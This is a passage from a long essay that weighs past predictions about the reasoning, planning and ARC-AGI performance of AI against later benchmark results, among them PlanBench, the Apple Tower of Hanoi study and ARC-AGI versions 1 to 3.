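
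The paradox has a mixed record as a forecasting rule, though. It implies that machines should have mastered language before vision, because vision evolved far earlier. But LeCun himself told Manyika that neural networks transformed speech recognition soon after 2010 and image recognition around 2013, before their great advances with text. Cars with automatic emergency braking were recognising obstacles years before any program could write a decent essay. The supply of suitable training data explains this order at least as well as evolution does, since researchers had large collections of labelled photographs long before they had recordings of robots at work.

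The paradox also doesn't support the route claim. Moravec thought physical skills would come late because seeing and moving take enormous amounts of computation, and he expected computers to become powerful enough within decades. His view is compatible with today's methods eventually producing those skills.

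## Reasoning and planning

LeCun thought that high-level reasoning could wait. Other forecasters named reasoning itself as the missing ability, but they did not all mean the same thing by it:

- Valid inference, in which each step follows from the ones before. A program can test this by checking every line of a proof or every move in a puzzle.
- Planning, or working out in advance a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The test is to carry out the plan in a simulation and see whether it gets there.
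- Causal inference, or working out what would happen if somebody acted, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. Experiments can answer the first sort of question. Nobody can rerun the past, so tests of the second sort use invented cases whose rules fix the answer.
- Solving problems unlike those in training. Testers take a familiar problem and disguise it or make it much larger. (ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, has a similar purpose.)

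For decades, computers have been able to plan. Hand-written planning programs solve many problems within seconds, and nobody takes this as a sign of general intelligence. The forecasts were about whether neural networks, or language models in particular, could learn to reason from examples.

### Curve fitting

The earliest of these forecasts were about neural networks in general. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) distinguished model-based systems, which represent knowledge explicitly and reason with it, from function-based systems, such as neural networks, which fit a function to examples. In his example, air blown into a balloon raises a lever. With enough measurements, a function-based system can learn how high the lever will go for any amount of air. But it can't predict what would happen if somebody pinched the balloon, because the function doesn't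 describe how the device works.

Darwiche thought that neural networks had so far matched abilities that many animals have, such as recognising objects and sounds, and he doubted that the method would be enough for human-level intelligence. He wrote that any behaviour is some function from inputs to outputs, so the question was whether that function was compact enough to store and whether a machine could learn it from the available data. He could not rule out that more data and computing power would raise the limit on what could be stored and learned. This makes his forecast hard to refute, but he correctly identified what it depended on.

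His colleague Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, was less cautious. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

1. Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y when we observe x.
2. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when somebody makes x happen.
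3. Counterfactuals, P(yₓ | x′, y′), are about what might have been. Given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely would y have been if x had happened instead?

Pearl holds that questions at one level cannot be answered with information from a lower level alone. For example, suppose half the patients with an illness have a severe case, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With the drug, 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover. Without it, 80% and 40% do, so the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. Yet only 58% of all the patients who took it recover, compared with 72% of those who didn't, because most who took it were severely ill.

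To correct for this, Pearl weights each group by its share of all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same sum without the drug gives 0.60, so the drug helps. But this calculation is right only if severity influenced who got the drug. If the drug had instead made some cases severe, the plain comparison of 58% with 72% would be correct, and the drug would be harmful. The records fit both explanations, however many patients they cover. Choosing between them requires something besides the data, which for Pearl is a causal model.

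Judea Pearl concluded that systems learning only from data "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning human-level AI. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that all the achievements of deep learning amounted to "just fitting a curve to data".

The mathematics is sound, but five years later Pearl withdrew the conclusion he had drawn from it. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him about ChatGPT, he replied that he had had to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked that text might itself contain causal information. For example, a language model can learn from text that aspirin relieves headaches without any patient's records. The restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text", he said. He had tried an example from a book he wrote with Mackenzie, in which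 two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked ChatGPT whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held his fire. ChatGPT needed several prompts but eventually explained that the other soldier's shot would have killed him anyway.

So Pearl had made much the same mistake about text as Bar-Hillel, and he admitted it. He still said ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not apply the lesson to a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations. That can be tested, but he gave no results. He also still thought machines needed causal models to reach general intelligence.

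Others have kept the original claim, including *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which calls nearly all current language models "provably restricted" to the level of association. Pearl's correction answers this, because the proof covers only systems whose data show how often things occur together, and language models are also trained on statements about causes, such as what aspirin does. The paper attributes any correct causal answers to regularities in the training data rather than "genuine causal understanding", so no correct answer could count against its claim.

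### Marcus's wall

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, also wrote about neural networks in general. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. He listed ten limits, including difficulty telling causes from correlations and drawing conclusions that a text doesn't state. He considered the failure to generalise the most important.

He had shown this in 1997 with small networks that learned to copy a binary number from input to output. He trained them only on even numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training had never required the networks to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would have seen that the rule was to repeat the input. Marcus believed that modern networks had the same weakness and did well only on problems close to their training examples.

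Marcus's solution was a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. In symbol manipulation, a program applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things. The rule x = y + 2, for example, works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, but he argued that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as humanlike flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems.

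He qualified most of the ten limits with "thus far", so those describe what the networks of 2018 lacked. He also suggested tests, such as answering open questions about any video or text, carrying over skills from one game to another, and having a robot put up tents or IKEA shelves by following the instructions. But he didn't set a date or a pass mark for any of them.

Four years later Marcus wrote a more combative essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). OpenAI had found that language models improved steadily with more data and computing power. Marcus replied that the models were improving at predicting words, which was not comprehension, and that the trend might not last. He wrote that progress was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing studies in which larger models did little better on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.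 He supported the case for symbols with a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program built on explicit rules outscored the best neural network by three to one.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling, or making models larger, would not lead to AGI. That was one of its themes, and nobody has refuted it, partly because there is no agreed test for AGI. But the essay also wrongly suggested that improvement in reasoning was already faltering.

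### Forecasts about planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a narrower claim about language models alone. He helped create *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark based on the problems researchers use to test planning programs. Its best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps.

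PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems with the names disguised. The disguise doesn't affect a planning program, because it uses only the rules, but a system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

Kambhampati's group described language models as approximate retrievers, which produce text resembling what they have seen, without working anything out. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) wrote that planning could not be "generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". Their results supported this, as the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the standard problems, but no such model solved even 5% of the disguised ones.

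The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in early 2024, arguing that no matter how large language models became or "how intensely we train them, they can't perform true planning". He described a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. GPT-4 failed to find the solution, which is to change the 4 to a 6. Newport thought such tasks require looking ahead to the effect of a change, but signals in a language model travel in only one direction, so it can't go back and try alternatives. He expected AI to plan only when developers combined language models with other kinds of program.

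A reader pointed out in the comments that a chatbot's own words feed back into its input, so it can write down a plan, examine it and change it. Newport's argument therefore applies to producing a single word, but not to producing a long piece of writing.

### Models that write out their working

Developers already knew that language models do better when they write down intermediate steps. In late 2024 they began to release models trained to do this at length, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview. The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes out long chains of working for problems with answers that a computer can check, such as sums or programming exercises. Training then makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1.

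Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview almost immediately, in a preliminary report called *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). (LLM stands for large language model and LRM for large reasoning model.) Valmeekam and colleagues then published fuller results:

| Test | Best ordinary language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
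| Mystery Blocksworld with random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |

On a harder set of problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. When the goal was impossible, it correctly identified this in 27% of cases and gave a complete plan that could not work in 54%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the solvable problems in the table in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

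Kambhampati's group accepted that o1 was a new kind of system, which they called an approximate reasoner, so their claim about ordinary language models still held. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model from 2025, solved 92% of Blocksworld problems but only 18% of a disguised version, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026). QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, did well on both, but it typically used 15,000–20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve a disguised problem. The group's claim was of limited use as a forecast, because it gave no indication that a different kind of training would soon remove much of the difficulty.

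Newport could not use that defense, because he had said that no amount of training would be enough. DeepSeek built R1 on the same underlying network as its ordinary model, V3, but trained it differently. If R1 can plan, his argument from the network's structure fails.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, provide the strongest evidence that such models can plan. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including package delivery and Blocksworld, with Blocksworld puzzles of up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools, so a model could not run a program to find the answer. A separate program checked every plan. They also disguised the problems in a second version by replacing all the names with random strings.

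| System | Problems solved, of 360 | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than a program that won a track at the latest international planning competition. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a disguised domain, such as a box-pushing game, from the rules alone. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with disguised names and 141 with clear names, so memory of similar puzzles can't account for much of its success on the disguised ones.

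The conventional planners still have some advantages. They run on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem, whereas the language models need many specialised chips and far more energy. Some planners can also guarantee the shortest possible plan, though Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for this. The language models' results were also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, less than half as many as the best planner.

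In another rerun, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%, fewer than o1-preview had. Across four sets of planning problems, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4's low score therefore probably reflects how it was run, perhaps with little or no written reasoning, more than the limit of what it could do.

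### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a team at Apple published the best-known case against reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, were wary of standard mathematics tests, because the models might have seen the questions in training. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disc moves at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
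- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap places by sliding or jumping. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the stacking puzzle that PlanBench uses.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. They tested DeepSeek's R1 against V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to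 write less working, although they were well below the token limit. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus welcomed the study as support for what he had argued since 1998. He pointed out that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time with seven discs (127 moves) and almost never with eight (255 moves). Any first-year student can write a program that solves the puzzle. He called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote".

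The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is decisive, but only for River Crossing, one of the four puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and the Apple team marked the models wrong for not solving such cases.

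The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a model with 64,000 tokens could list a solution for 12 discs but not 13. That makes the largest puzzles unfair, but the collapse came at around eight discs, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

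Simple slips don't easily explain the collapse either. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, p. If its success rate on 127 moves is 80%, then p¹²⁷ = 0.8, and its success rate on 255 moves should be p²⁵⁵, or about 64%. So if Claude's success rate with seven discs was close to 80%, a constant rate of slips can't explain why it failed almost every time with eight. Stopping early would explain this, as would losing track of the position as the list of moves grew longer.

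Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. This shows they knew the method, though perhaps only because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise with many published solutions.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, gave Marcus a better reason to worry. The team had also supplied the models with the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, and this did not help. The result is evidence that the models don't reliably reason step by step, but it is weak evidence about planning, since a model that has the method doesn't need to find a plan. Lawsen similarly points out that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but each one is easy to choose, whereas a shorter Blocks World puzzle can be much harder.

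Marcus accepted that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. But he said that people invented computers to do such things reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's accuracy. That is a reasonable engineering goal, but it is too strict a test of whether a machine can reason, because people would fail it too.

Later models can solve larger problems before their accuracy collapses. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size, and it solved 73% of them without help. Corrêa and colleagues tested models that produced several correct plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps. So the collapse in the Apple study was not a fixed limit on how many correct steps in a row such a model can produce. Accuracy still falls as problems grow, and each of these models fails on some of the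 larger ones.

### Were the gains symbolic?

Marcus has a defence that doesn't depend on the Apple study. Today's best systems combine language models with the ability to write and run code, use search engines and call other programs, and he counts these additions as the symbolic parts he had been asking for. On this account he was right about the route to better AI, because AI improved when developers stopped relying on neural networks alone. In his Nautilus essay he had already counted AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a hybrid, because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Darwiche had made the same point in 2017.

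The defence is strong for agents, which did about twice as well in the simulated software company when they had a command line. It also fits some planning results. When La Malfa and colleagues let GPT-5.4 translate Mystery Blocksworld problems into a formal language and pass them to a conventional planner, its score rose from 33.3% to 100%.

External tools don't explain the other planning results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on those problems by itself and 97.3% with the planner. On a hard version of Sokoban, the box-pushing game, adding the planner cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20%. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models no tools, and R1 solved 157 problems in their test, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1. R1 can't have relied on a program hidden by the company that made it, because anyone can download the model and run it, as the Apple team did on its own servers.

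Reasoning models solve new problems without the symbolic program that checked their answers during training. A defender could still call them hybrids because of that training, but the same argument would also apply to systems that Marcus has used as examples of deep learning's limits. One example in his 2018 appraisal was DeepMind's Atari player, which learned from the scores that a game program gave it.

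Another possible reply is that the networks have learned to manipulate symbols internally. That may well be true, and Marcus wrote in 2022 that the lists of numbers networks use to represent words "look remarkably like symbols". But if so, training a neural network can produce symbol manipulation without anyone building it in, which his route claim denied.

Marcus was right to doubt that larger text predictors would be enough by themselves, at least for planning. GPT-4.1 was far larger than the models he criticised in 2018, but it solved none of the disguised problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test. Reinforcement learning on long chains of working seems to have made much of the difference, so Marcus was wrong if he meant that the models needed a separate symbolic system.

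Testing each new generation of models with and without tools, on fresh problems of increasing size, could give better evidence. If scores without tools level off while scores with tools keep rising, Marcus's account gains support. If both keep rising, training explains more of the progress. Researchers would also need to record what the tools contribute. In 2018 Marcus proposed that neural networks should handle perception and symbolic systems should handle inference and abstraction. A model that hands a problem to a ready-made planner roughly follows that division of labour, but one that works out how to solve an unfamiliar problem and then writes a program to do the arithmetic does not, because the neural network has done the hardest part of the reasoning.

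Testing whether networks can go beyond their training is harder, because companies rarely publish all of a model's training data. Researchers could repeat Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers on a modern network whose training data they control completely. Records of how AI found its mathematical proofs in 2026 would also help, if they showed whether proof-checking software guided the search or only confirmed the result afterwards.

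## ARC-AGI, a reasoning test replaced by harder versions

Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers tested whether a network could go beyond its training examples. François Chollet defined intelligence as a broader version of that ability and built a test for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a known task, such as chess, doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He thought intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns to do things it wasn't prepared for.

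For each task, his formula comes down to this:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The result is an average over many tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Prior knowledge is what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the useful new information it received while learning. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.7, their skill is divided by the totals, 0.2 and 0.8, so the first scores four times as high.

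Nobody can compute this exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, then a new input. The solver has three attempts to draw the missing output and must get every square right. The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge, and assume only what some developmental psychologists think people are born knowing, such as small numbers, basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

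### One puzzle, step by step

In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a one-row version, made up for illustration, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . . B | . . . R B |
| Example 2 | . R . B . | . . R B . |
| Test | B . . . R | ? |

"Move red three squares to the right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves only one square. "Move red to the right until something blocks it" fits both, but in the test red starts at the right-hand edge, so this rule would leave it there. "Move red towards blue until they touch" also fits both examples and gives the correct answer in the test, B R . . .

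The second rule shows what Chollet means by the difficulty of generalising. It works perfectly on the examples and fails on the test.

He reported that people could solve most of the puzzles without practice. His evidence was thin, since he had checked only that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each puzzle.

### What Chollet predicted

In 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could make meaningful progress on ARC. He also wrote that a machine that solved the puzzles as well as people do would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. It would have what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, as opposed to stored knowledge. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them with hopes in the 1970s that progress in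 chess would lead to broader abilities.

By mid-2024 Chollet was more confident about what would not lead to AGI. Freethink summed up his position in the headline *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. That June he and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a $1 million contest to beat the test. In an interview at the time, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet* (2024), he compared a language model to a database and said that enlarging it did not increase its intelligence "one bit". He also thought OpenAI had delayed AGI by drawing researchers to language models and by prompting companies to stop publishing their methods.

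Chollet claimed that language models could not adapt to anything new. In his account, they store millions of small programs absorbed from text and retrieve whichever one fits the prompt, but can't combine them into a new program for a new problem. He also claimed that making the models larger would not change this. His evidence for both claims was the models' scores on ARC.

### The o3 result

Those scores were very low until late 2024. The table combines figures from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) and Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The systems were not all tested on the same set of puzzles.

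| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | |
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | up to 32% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing and improving programs (2024) | 53% | |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle (December 2024) | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the better o3 result cost roughly 900 times as much as human labour. The o3 costs are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for the model, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but nobody has reported how much it helped. ARC Prize confirmed that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had tested.

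Systems other than language models also did well on the test. Chollet acknowledged that programs that simply tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a combination of contest entries that used little computing power could now score 81%. In 2019 he had said he would use competitions to expose shortcuts of this kind.

He nevertheless treated the o3 result as a breakthrough and rejected the idea that it was only brute force. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never met, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Only six months after the interview, he had withdrawn his claim that this ability was absent, at least for o3.

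He stood by his claim about the route. He argued that no amount of extra computing power would have given GPT-4 such a score, so the result proved that "architecture is everything". He guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning while a second model judged them, which would have resembled the program search he had long recommended. OpenAI had not disclosed its method, and he admitted he was speculating.

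The narrow claim that making text predictors larger would not be enough alone held up, since their scores had stayed near the bottom of the scale for four years. But calling language models a dead end was wrong if that meant researchers had to abandon them to get this ability, because o3 is a language model with further training.

By the summer of 2025, Chollet had also shortened his estimate of the time left before AGI from about ten years to about five.

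### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025, keeping the same format but designing it to resist brute force. In December 2024, Chollet had forecast that o3 might score under 30% on it even with heavy computing, while a smart person could score over 95% without training.

Contest entries run offline on a small budget, $50 for 120 puzzles according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize anyone had won, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

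Cost is no longer much of an objection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model, compressed to run on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step checked and revised their answers. Chollet sketched a similar system in 2019, which would write candidate programs and keep the best, but he expected people to design a special programming language for it first.

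### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to work out by experimenting what the actions do and what counts as winning.

According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the player used with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A system loses points for using more actions than the baseline, so a score of 30% doesn't mean it finished 30% of the levels.

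At launch, the best models scored under 1%. In May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score, 7.78%.

The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the test software. The score tripled when OpenAI used its own software, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history when space ran out.

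ARC Prize now reports results both ways. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while an alternative, the "provider adapter", also preserves its reasoning. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the rest from Faisal:

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
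| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The standard setup compares companies' models on equal terms, but the other column is a fairer comparison between models and people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking two moves ago. By that measure, models reached the human baseline within six months of the launch. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

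Other teams raised scores with more elaborate software. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. They report a score of 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. These results are weaker evidence about the models, because the software's designers had already decided how to approach an unknown game and so, in Chollet's terms, supplied some of the prior knowledge. The provider adapter includes no such guidance, yet ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra working out compact logical rules for the games and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

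Low-cost systems score almost as high. In the 2026 contest, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. The $700,000 Grand Prize for this version remains unclaimed.

### What changed between versions

A harder test looks like an excuse if its designers announce it only after machines have beaten the old one. ARC Prize mostly avoids this charge. Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, but he wrote this in the article about o3's success, when machines were already beating the first version. The evidence of early planning is stronger for ARC-AGI-3. The same article announced that work on it had begun, and ARC Prize had published lessons from a preview by August 2025, over a year before anyone won the Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-2.

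When Chollet listed the weaknesses of his puzzles in 2019, he already suggested an interactive test in which the solver could ask for new examples and get feedback, with a score based on how much feedback it needed. He also proposed testing game-playing systems on unfamiliar variants of their games. These proposals came years before the models of 2026, so he could not have chosen that direction to make those models fail.

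Chollet's basic definition has also stayed much the same. In September 2026 ARC Prize defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But the meaning of "efficiently" has changed. In 2019 Chollet was interested in how little information a system needed, and left computing costs as a possible later addition. After o3, ARC Prize required everyone to report costs. Reporting them matters because systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found. ARC-AGI-3 then added a count of actions.

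None of these measures covers everything in the formula. Counting actions captures what a system learns during a game but leaves out its training, which for a language model includes more text than anyone could read and may include thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concedes that even a carefully designed set of fixed puzzles can lose its value as developers train on material aimed at it. A perfect score therefore shows that a system can learn new games of this kind as quickly as people, but it doesn't give the system's intelligence by Chollet's definition, because that requires dividing by prior knowledge and experience, which nobody has measured.

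The larger change was that passing the test, which Chollet had once treated as strong evidence of general ability, became one step in a series. In 2019 he thought a human-level solver would be able to take on a wide range of tasks that need human-like intelligence. In 2024 he wrote that passing "does not equate to achieving AGI", and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. The two statements are compatible if o3 was not yet a human-level solver, and he had never promised that the first version of the test would be conclusive.

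He did write that the series would end with the arrival of AGI, when nobody can devise any more tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". By this standard, a single new task of that kind shows that AGI has not arrived. Showing that no such task exists is much harder, because a team that fails to find one may not have looked hard enough.

### The case that each version selects for failure

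The designers openly choose tasks that models do badly. *ARC Prize 2025* states the principle behind every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* describes benchmarks built from "tasks that humans complete easily, but are difficult for AIs". Critics can object that this guarantees a low score at launch, which makes the score weak evidence of how much models lack.

Suppose people find 1,000 kinds of puzzle easy, and models can do 950 of them. Designers can draw on the other 50 to publish a test on which every model scores close to zero. When models can do 980, designers can publish another such test using the last 20. Models score close to zero both times, even though the number of kinds they can't do has fallen by more than half.

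Other criticisms concern what the test measures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts Chollet's definition as workable but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. Chollet himself acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet established whether success at ARC predicts success at anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol is an awkward case for him on this point, because it settled an open mathematical problem while scoring under 8% on games that people can pick up without instructions.

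Choosing tasks that current AI fails is a reasonable way to find what remains to be done, and ARC Prize describes its purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. But scores on tasks chosen this way don't measure AI's overall ability. The critics are right that the launch scores can't support a forecast that AI is about to stall, since the scores show at most that some gap exists.

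How long each version lasted is better evidence about the size of the gap. The first lasted five years, from 2019 to the o3 result. Contest entrants took about 21 months to pass 85% on the second. The third lasted a little over five months before GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. These periods are not strictly comparable, because the second figure comes from cheap offline systems and far more people were working on the later versions. But if current methods were reaching their limits, we would expect each harder test to last longer.

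Success on these tests can also reflect a narrower ability than it appears to. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the first version, which models have nearly mastered, to test whether a system that solves a puzzle has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related problems. Tests like this examine the same ability more thoroughly, without requiring researchers to find a new weakness.

ARC Prize is instead preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The new version will follow the rule Chollet set in 2024 if ordinary people can do these tasks easily. Otherwise, a low score will no longer show that machines lack something people have.

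## Original discovery and learning on the job

ARC Prize plans to test the "invention gap", a new name for one of the oldest complaints about computers, that they never come up with anything themselves. That complaint became more prominent as models' reasoning scores rose, and so did a newer one, that a language model doesn't get better at a job by doing it.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Later writers turned her remark about this one machine into a forecast about all machines.

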